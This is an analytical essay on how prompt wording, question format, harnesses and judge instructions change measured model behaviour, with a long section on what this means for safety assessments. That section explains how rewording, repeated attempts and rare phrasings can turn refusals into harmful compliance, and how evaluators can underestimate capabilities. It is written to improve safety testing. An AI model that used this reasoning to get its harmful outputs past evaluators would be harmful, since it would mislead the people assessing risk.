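The disputes over analogies and theory of mind compare people and models on puzzles. Social scientists have a more practical reason to make the comparison, because they increasingly use models to label texts, a job people used to do.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions the same and varied the set-up in 12 ways. The models judged the two categories together or separately, saw one tweet or six at a time, and sometimes stated their confidence. The team measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The typical kappa was 0.91 when the same model repeated the same set-up and 0.76 when the set-up changed. Relying on repeated runs alone would therefore have made the labels look more stable than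 they were.

The team then compared the models with people who had labelled the same tweets under five versions of the task. They calculated how much the share of tweets with each label varied from one version to another:

| Label | Standard deviation, people | Standard deviation, models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 points | 4.6 points | 1.4 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 1.9 |

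The model figures come from the six set-ups in which models did not have to state their confidence, because the people had not stated theirs. These six set-ups still differed from the human ones.

The ratios probably overstate the difference between one model and one person. Each human figure pools many people's judgements, so individual reactions to a set-up partly cancel out. Each model's labels come from that model alone, and a change that raised one model's labels often lowered another's, so a panel of models might have varied less.

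Asking about both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. A researcher who had tested the questions only on people would have made the wrong correction for the models. Reiter and colleagues kept the wording constant, so their study concerns layout and order.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) asked in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* whether models and people have trouble with the same texts. The three researchers and 13 models labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written rules. All but the oldest model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

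Models also disagreed more often on the texts that divided the researchers. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 8% of the time when the researchers were unanimous and 25% of the time when they were split. For most models, small changes to the prompt also changed significantly more labels on the texts that divided the researchers. Much of the variation in the models' labels therefore had a cause that affected people too, such as an ambiguous text or an unclear rule.

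To test this, the team rewrote the rules for one study. The researchers' agreement among themselves, on a scale similar to kappa, rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the researchers. Two small models did worse with the longer rules.

These results favour the view that unclear tasks are to blame, at least for judgements with no certain right answer. They are weaker evidence about questions that have one. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested models on computer programs rewritten to be harder to read without changing what they do. Programs that were hard for people also tended to be hard for four small models trained to reason, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. For models trained to write code or follow instructions, the correlation was close to zero.

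### One wording per person

In most of these experiments each person sees only one version of an item, while a model can answer all of them. Such experiments can't show exactly how many people would change their answer if the wording changed. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 72% of the students given one version took the certain outcome, compared with 22% of those given the other. If the two groups were alike, between 50% and 94% of people would have chosen differently under the other wording. The share would be 50% if everyone who took the certain outcome in the second version would also have taken it in the first, and 94% if nobody would have taken it in both.

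The same problem affects questions with correct answers. Suppose two groups of people answer an item that has five wordings. In the first group, 80% of people get it right under every wording and the rest always get it wrong. In the second, everyone gets it right under four wordings and wrong under the fifth, but the difficult wording differs from person to person. If each person sees only one wording, both groups score about 80% under every wording, even though the share of people who would get all five right is 80% in the first group and 0% in the second.

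The share of problems that people solve in every wording is usually unknown. An evaluator can compare Phi-4's 93% on school maths problems in their original wording with a human score from an ordinary test. There is no human score to compare with the 38% that Phi-4 solves in every wording, because nobody has given the same person 20 versions of each problem.

Researchers have a good reason not to give the same person several wordings of a question. People remember the question and their answer, notice the repetition, and get bored. A model keeps no memory of earlier questions if the evaluator sends each one separately. One solution for people is to test them again after several weeks, with half of the items reworded and half unchanged. The unchanged items show how often people change their answers for reasons other than wording, as resampling does for a model. If people changed 8% of their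 answers to the unchanged items and 11% of those to the reworded ones, wording would account for about three percentage points.

An evaluator can also confuse variation between people with variation within one model. Each person in the riddle study answered six riddles, while each model answered all 60 ten times. Ten runs of one model are repeated answers from a single test-taker, so they don't measure how much test-takers differ. People differ a great deal, as Webb and colleagues found with their 57 students, so a model that scores below the human average may still score above many individuals.

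### Whether an item works the same way for both groups

Test designers have a term for a test that measures the same thing in two groups, which is measurement invariance. For a single item, it means that people and models with equal ability have an equal chance of getting the item right:

P(correct | ability, person) = P(correct | ability, model)

Suppose some people and some models all scored 70% on a test, not counting one item. If 70% of the people solved that item but only 40% of the models did, the item is harder for these models than for people who do equally well on the rest of the test. School examiners use the same check to find questions such as an arithmetic problem that is harder for pupils who have never seen cricket.

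The riddles clearly fail this check. People and models had almost the same overall score, but the models did 34 points better on genuine riddles and 30 points worse on altered ones. Saying that both groups score about 67% is correct but nearly useless, because the score would change if the test contained more riddles of either kind.

Wording can break invariance too. If a wording confuses only models, or only people, the gap between their scores depends on which wording the evaluator chose. Averaging over many wordings helps when some favor models and others favor people, but not when they all favor one side, for example because the evaluator adjusted the prompts to one model and never tried the questions on people.

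Examiners often remove items that work differently for different groups, but doing so automatically would be a mistake here. An item can favour people because they are better at the ability being tested or for a reason unrelated to it. Deleting every grid with a moved cell would make GPT-4 look more human only by removing the evidence of how it differs from people. Statistics alone can't determine which items to remove, because they compare each item with the rest of the test. They can show that the two kinds of riddle work differently, but not which kind measures reasoning better. Webb and colleagues disagree with Lewis and Mitchell on a question of this kind, whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy.

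The check also needs many test-takers in each group. It is easy to recruit a few hundred people, but nine models from a handful of companies, probably trained on much of the same text, are a poor basis for conclusions about models in general.

### What a fair comparison would need

1. **The same help.** Both groups need equivalent instructions, practice examples and room to reason. Since help may benefit one group more, the evaluator should test both with and without it, as Lampinen's result suggests.
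2. **Items that are new to both.** If the evaluator discards a person's answer because the person knew the item, the same rule should apply to a model that can recite it.
3. **The same wordings.** The evaluator assigns them to people at random, and some people return later to answer reworded and repeated items.
4. **The same rules for discarding answers.** Lewis and Mitchell rejected people who failed an attention check. Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 again whenever it declined to answer. Both choices are sensible, but each removes failures from one side only.
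5. **Individuals compared with individuals.** A single model belongs beside the range of individual people, and a panel of models beside the average of a crowd.
6. **Errors sorted by kind.** The evaluator should publish which items each group failed and how, alongside the totals.

The evaluator also has to decide which people to recruit. Nakamura and colleagues gave some of their texts to 165 paid online workers as well, who agreed with the researchers less than the recent models did. The models were better annotators than the online workers and about equal to the researchers.

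## What wording effects mean for safety assessments

Most safety assessments rest on either the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as break into a hospital's network, or the claim that it will not behave badly, for example by deceiving its users. The second claim is about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. Each of the three readings of wording effects can falsely reassure people, depending on which claim the evaluator is making.

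Suppose a model attempts a hacking task under 50 different wordings and succeeds under two. On the strong robustness view, it lacks a robust ability to do the task. On the measurement-error view, its success rate is about 4%. On the third view, the other 48 wordings may have been unclear, or the scoring code may have missed some successes. A hospital that could be attacked needs to know whether an attacker who keeps trying will get in.

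### Claims that a model cannot do something dangerous

The weakest of the three kinds of capability claim is that a model can do a task at least sometimes. One wording that works is enough to establish this, and so to refute an assessment that the model cannot do the task. It is fair to criticize a product for being brittle, but brittleness gives the hospital little protection, because an attacker whose first request fails can write another.

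The average also understates the danger. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 4% and 50 attempts, that is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. The result depends on the attempts being independent, and an average of 4% can arise in ways that make them anything but:

| Where the 4% comes from | Chance of success after 50 runs of one wording | Chance of success after one run of each of 50 wordings |
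|---|---|---|
| Chance, on every run | 87% | 87% |
| 4% of wordings always work and the rest never do | 4% | 87% |
| 4% of tasks always work, in any wording, and the rest never do | 4% | 4% |

An evaluator who ran one wording once per task would see about 4% in all three cases. Rerunning the same wording would distinguish the first case from the other two, and rewording the prompt would distinguish the second from the third.

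The attacker also has to recognise a success. That is easy with a break-in, which either works or doesn't, but much harder with a long technical procedure that takes weeks and expensive materials to try out. Someone with 50 procedures, two of them correct, may be no better off than before. So the 87% applies to tasks where answers are easy to check, and evaluators should say whether theirs is one.

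A scoring rule that misses correct answers makes a model look worse than it is on a maths test, but safer than it is on a test of dangerous skills. Refusals cause the same problem, because a model that declines a hacking task may still be able to do it. Evaluators therefore have to read the failed replies before concluding that a model cannot do a task.

### How hard evaluators have to look

Evaluators can guard against wording effects by finding the wording that works before an attacker does. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission in July 2025, commit to drawing out their models' capabilities as well as realistic misusers could. In its 2024 guidelines, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, tells evaluators to separate real failures from spurious ones, which modest extra work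 on the prompt or tools would fix.

These documents set a level of effort but leave much of the testing design to the evaluator. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, points out that neither the EU's AI Act nor NIST's AI 800-2 guidance requires developers to repeat safety tests in different question formats or harnesses. He adds that Anthropic, and later OpenAI and Google DeepMind, began testing for dangerous capabilities inside harnesses, but that developers do not do this for the bias or truthfulness benchmarks in their model cards.

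"Realistic misuser" is a usable standard only with numbers attached. The earlier section reported no successes in 640 attempts, so by the rule of three the true success rate is probably below 3/640, or about 0.47%. At a rate of 0.47%, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate would have to be under about 1 in 10,000, and an evaluator would need around 29,000 attempts without a success to support that claim. Few evaluators can run that many on a task that takes an agent several hours. They can instead test an easier version of the task, or use stronger help than an attacker would have, and treat failure there as evidence that the attacker would fail too.

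### Picking the best wording also picks up luck

People who treat wording effects as measurement error can reasonably object to the advice to look for the best wording, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, as with the developer who published the best of eight set-ups.

Suppose a model succeeds on a task 4% of the time whatever the wording, and an evaluator runs each of 50 wordings 20 times. About 89% of the time, at least one wording will produce three or more successes, an apparent success rate of at least 15%, even though all 50 are equally good.

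Retesting on fresh runs corrects this. The evaluator picks the most successful wording, runs it another 200 times and reports only the new result. If the wording made no difference, about 8 of the new runs will succeed. If it raised the success rate to 15%, about 30 will. The same procedure works for the worst wording in a test of bad behaviour.

Retesting corrects the estimate for that wording, but the earlier successes still count. The model did break into the test network, even if by luck, and an attacker can be lucky too. The evaluator should report both the retested rate and the total, which in this example would be about 40 successes in 1,000 runs.

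Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, found that a model may refuse a harmful request in one surface form and comply in another, even when its overall rate of unsafe replies barely changes. They reran the original form of 370 requests five times on two of their five models, at temperature zero. No request that had received a safe reply received an unsafe one on the reruns. Chance can therefore account for very little of the difference between forms in those two models, though it would account for more at the higher temperatures common in chat products.

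### Rare lapses across millions of requests

The average is the more dangerous summary for the second kind of claim, that a model will not behave badly. A model that lapses once in 100,000 requests behaves well 99.999% of the time, but it lapses about 100 times over 10 million requests. An evaluator who tried 1,000 prompts would have a 99% chance of seeing no lapse.

Whether 100 lapses in 10 million requests matter depends on what the lapses are. A hundred rude replies are a nuisance, but an agent deleting a company's records 100 times is a serious problem, even if it handled every other request properly.

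Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a safety test can miss by checking only one reply. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests that the models were trained to refuse, with no attempt to trick them. They took each model's most probable reply to each request, then sampled 10,000 replies to every request at temperature 1. A judge model marked each sampled reply as harmful or not.

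| Model | Requests with a harmful most-probable reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B tied on the usual test but were ten points apart after 10,000 replies. Both are small models, so these figures can't be used to estimate the rates in a current commercial system.

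The second column is also reliable only if the judge makes very few errors. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of requests that never produced a harmful reply as having produced one. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge was much more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies. Still, anyone who counts events this rare should have people read the flagged replies.

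Angell and colleagues also report that ordinary rewrites of a request, not designed to get around a model's training, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 requests in most wordings, but once in 1,000 in a wording that 1% of people use. Out of 10 million requests, the 100,000 in the rare wording would produce about 100 harmful replies, and the other 9.9 million would produce about 99. The rare wording roughly doubles the total, so an evaluator who tested only common wordings would miss about half of the harmful replies.

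### Forecasting lapses that nobody has seen yet

A developer cannot run 10 million test requests before every release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict large-scale behaviour from small tests. They start from each request's own probability of producing the bad behaviour, p₁ for the first request, p₂ for the second and so on. If the model answers each of n requests once, the chance of at least one bad reply is:

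1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the repeated-attempts formula without the assumption that every attempt has the same chance. It also shows why an average can mislead. If 999 requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm and one request has a 50% chance, the average is about 0.05%, but that one request accounts for almost all the danger. An evaluator who tested a random 100 of the 1,000 requests would miss it 90% of the time.

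Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found that the highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of requests grew, so they could extend the trend beyond their test set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

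For the most dangerous single request, the forecasts across all test sizes came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases. These are the more serious errors for a safety assessment because they would lead a developer to expect fewer harmful replies than the model later produces.

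The method also assumes that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests per substance from one set of instructions and split them into test and deployment sets, so the assumption held by design. Real users may word requests in ways the test set does not include. In the example with the rare bad wording, a forecast based only on common wordings would be about half the true figure, however many requests it used.

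### Safety scores that change with the question format

Developers usually report bias, truthfulness and similar traits as benchmark scores. Gringras asked whether those scores change when the model works inside a harness, as it often does in real products. He tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Four benchmarks measured bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three harnesses, for a total of 60,112 scored replies.

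With direct questions, 75.9% of replies counted as safe. Two harnesses, one that let the model reason in steps with simple tools and one that added a critic, changed that figure by less than one percentage point. It fell to 68.6% with a third harness, which split each question into smaller ones for separate copies of the model and then combined their answers.

A flaw in the test caused part of the drop. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the copies were usually not given the answer options. Gringras reran 200 of the questions on five models with the options restored. Four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

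He then ran a smaller experiment on the question format, with 220 questions, five models and 4,400 replies. Each question appeared once with answer options and once without.

| Test | Safe or correct, multiple-choice | Safe or correct, open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
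| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the format moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 points and changed which model scored best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% with answer options, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% without them.

This is not rewording in Messing's strict sense, because the answer format changed. The scoring also differed. Code extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge model marked the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could have produced part of the gap. Gringras accepts this and treats the differences as properties of the whole test procedure, not of the models' underlying safety.

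Averaging over models also hid large changes in individual models' scores in this study. With the question-splitting harness, Opus 4.6's sycophancy score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, but the average over the five models tested rose by only 0.4. A developer relying on the average would have concluded that the harness made no difference to the model it was about to release.

Gringras also used generalizability theory to estimate how reliable a single combined safety score would be. His estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval runs from no reliability to very good reliability, so six models and four benchmarks were too few to tell whether combined safety scores are reliable. He argues that a developer should not base a release decision on a score with so much uncertainty.

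Another reason for caution is that Gringras, the paper's only author, built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested. Choices about prompts and answer extraction may have suited that model without anyone noticing. When he left Opus out, the loss from the question-splitting harness shrank from 7.3 points to 5.6. He has released the code and asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built by a different model. The benchmarks also cover fairly mild faults, and he did not test dangerous skills or deliberate deception.

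### The wording of the judge's instructions

In an earlier version of his paper, Gringras identified refusals by searching for key phrases. When he compared that method with a judge model, four of his five exploratory findings turned out to be false, reversed or exaggerated. For example, DeepSeek appeared to have become 14.2 points worse under the key-phrase search but 3.6 points better under the judge model.

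Using a model as the judge adds another wording problem, because someone also has to write the judge's instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected replies from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every reply once under each of 12 versions of its instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm but differed in whether the judge assessed the reply claim by claim or as a whole, whether the instructions addressed the judge as an expert, and how the sentences were phrased.

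The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a gap of 24.2 points, even though the replies were the same each time. Judging instructions that differed only in phrasing produced gaps of up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's share moved by only 2.1 points, partly because so few of its replies were borderline.

Most of the movement came from copyright requests, where the share of replies judged harmful varied by 39.6 points between instructions. It varied by 4.3 points on chemical and biological weapons, 3.5 on cybercrime and not at all on harassment. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they have a large effect on the total. How much a paraphrase of a song may borrow is a matter of opinion, and the judge seems to have been sensitive to its instructions mainly where careful people might disagree. This may also help explain why the wording of judges' instructions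 mattered so little in Messing's safety test.

The order of the models was fairly stable. DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe and MiniMax M2 as the safest under nearly every version, while models in the middle, such as GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, often swapped places. A buyer who wants to avoid the worst model could probably rely on any of the 12 versions, but the choice of version would matter to a regulator who sets a limit such as 20% harmful replies, because DeepSeek V3 would pass under three versions and fail under nine.

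Averaging over the 12 versions would give a steadier figure but not necessarily a more accurate one. One phrasing in each group of three was consistently stricter than the other two, and Zhang had no human verdicts to show whether the strict or the lenient versions were right. For judges, then, treating wording effects as measurement error and averaging them out is not enough, and people also need to label a sample of the disputed replies.

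### Whether a model has stable values to measure

People often describe a model as honest, left-leaning or culturally Western, and expect it to behave that way in new situations. If a model's answers to questions about values change with the wording, there may be no such trait to measure.

In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues raised doubts about the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire that researchers were using to measure models' politics. Answers changed when the prompt was paraphrased and when the models could reply freely instead of choosing from the listed options.

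Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the problem into numbers. They gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, covering subjects such as trust, religion and national pride. Researchers use the answers to place countries on a two-dimensional cultural map. Nguyen and Ahmad varied the instructions in 30 ways, with three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) and ten descriptions of the respondent, and reran one version ten times. For each model and question, they calculated:

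noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across reruns + spread across wordings) / spread between models

In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the noise in a model's answers was larger than the typical difference between models. The highest ratio of noise to typical difference was 5.56. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

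The ratio measures whether the questions can distinguish between models, not whether a model has a stable value. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer to a question, the spread between them would be close to zero, and even a small variation would push the ratio above 1. The formula also adds the two kinds of noise, which overstates their combined size. If both are 0.6 and the spread between models is 1, the ratio is 1.2, but combining them as independent errors would give 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper bound, so some of the 49 cases could fall below 1 under the other method.

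One broad finding held up despite the noise, although the exact positions of individual models did not. Under neutral instructions, all ten models that gave enough answers to appear on the map landed in the half associated with self-expression, which matches earlier research on GPT models.

Psychologists once had a similar dispute about people. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that a person's behavior in one situation is a weak guide to their behavior in another, and some readers concluded that personality traits do not exist. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that averages over many days were much more stable than single acts. A person who is punctual on average can still be late on a particular day.

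A recent test of models' decisions fits Epstein's reply. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes everyday emergencies in which a person or animal faces little risk and an object faces immediate damage. In one, rain falls on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. Asked which they would move under cover first, models often choose the dog.

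To test whether that tendency depended on phrasing, the team had a model rewrite each of the 285 questions once and kept the 262 rewrites that two other models accepted as equivalent. Four models then answered each rewrite four times.

| Model | Chose the person or animal, original wording | Chose the person or animal, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% |
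| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% |

None of these changes was statistically reliable, and neither was any change in the number of questions that drew at least one such choice. In a separate experiment on models' written reasoning, replacing a sentence that put living things before property with a neutral one cut choices of the person or animal by 10 to 15 points in three Qwen models. Paraphrasing the sentence did not have that effect, so these models seem to respond more to a sentence's meaning than to its phrasing.

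This is fair evidence that a tendency can survive rewording, but the data for Jev are compatible with anything from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10. The rewrites kept the two options in their original order and added no new considerations, and Li and colleagues say the result does not rule out effects from other kinds of rewording. They also compared totals, which would not reveal a model like Model B.

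Individual answers varied even without rewording. Across four runs of the original questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its choice at least once on about 35% of them. It makes the unwanted choice at a stable rate, roughly one time in seven, but that rate cannot be used to predict what it will do with a particular dog and a particular painting. The rate may be enough for a researcher surveying models' values, but a robot's owner would also want to know which situations produce the unwanted choice.

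### Which figure to report for which claim

| Claim | What variation with wording means for it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do this dangerous task | One wording that works refutes the claim | Successes out of all attempts, the retested success rate of the best wording, and the effort spent on elicitation |
| A persistent attacker will not succeed | Failed wordings cost the attacker little if successes are easy to recognise | The chance of at least one success in a stated number of attempts, with new wordings as well as reruns |
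| The model rarely misbehaves in ordinary use | A rare wording can cause a large share of the lapses | The lapse rate on wordings like those of real users, its upper limit, and the expected number of lapses at the planned scale, sorted by severity |
| The model never does this | One repeatable lapse refutes the claim | The number of varied prompts tried without a lapse, and the highest lapse rate compatible with that |
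| Model X is safer than Model Y | A format, harness or judge may favour one of them | The difference under each set-up, and how often the order reverses |
| A given share of the model's replies are harmful | The judge's instructions partly determine the figure | The range across several judge wordings, and agreement with human labels on disputed replies |
| The model holds a particular value | The answer may reflect the tone or options of the question | The average over wordings and reruns, its spread, and the size of the differences between models |
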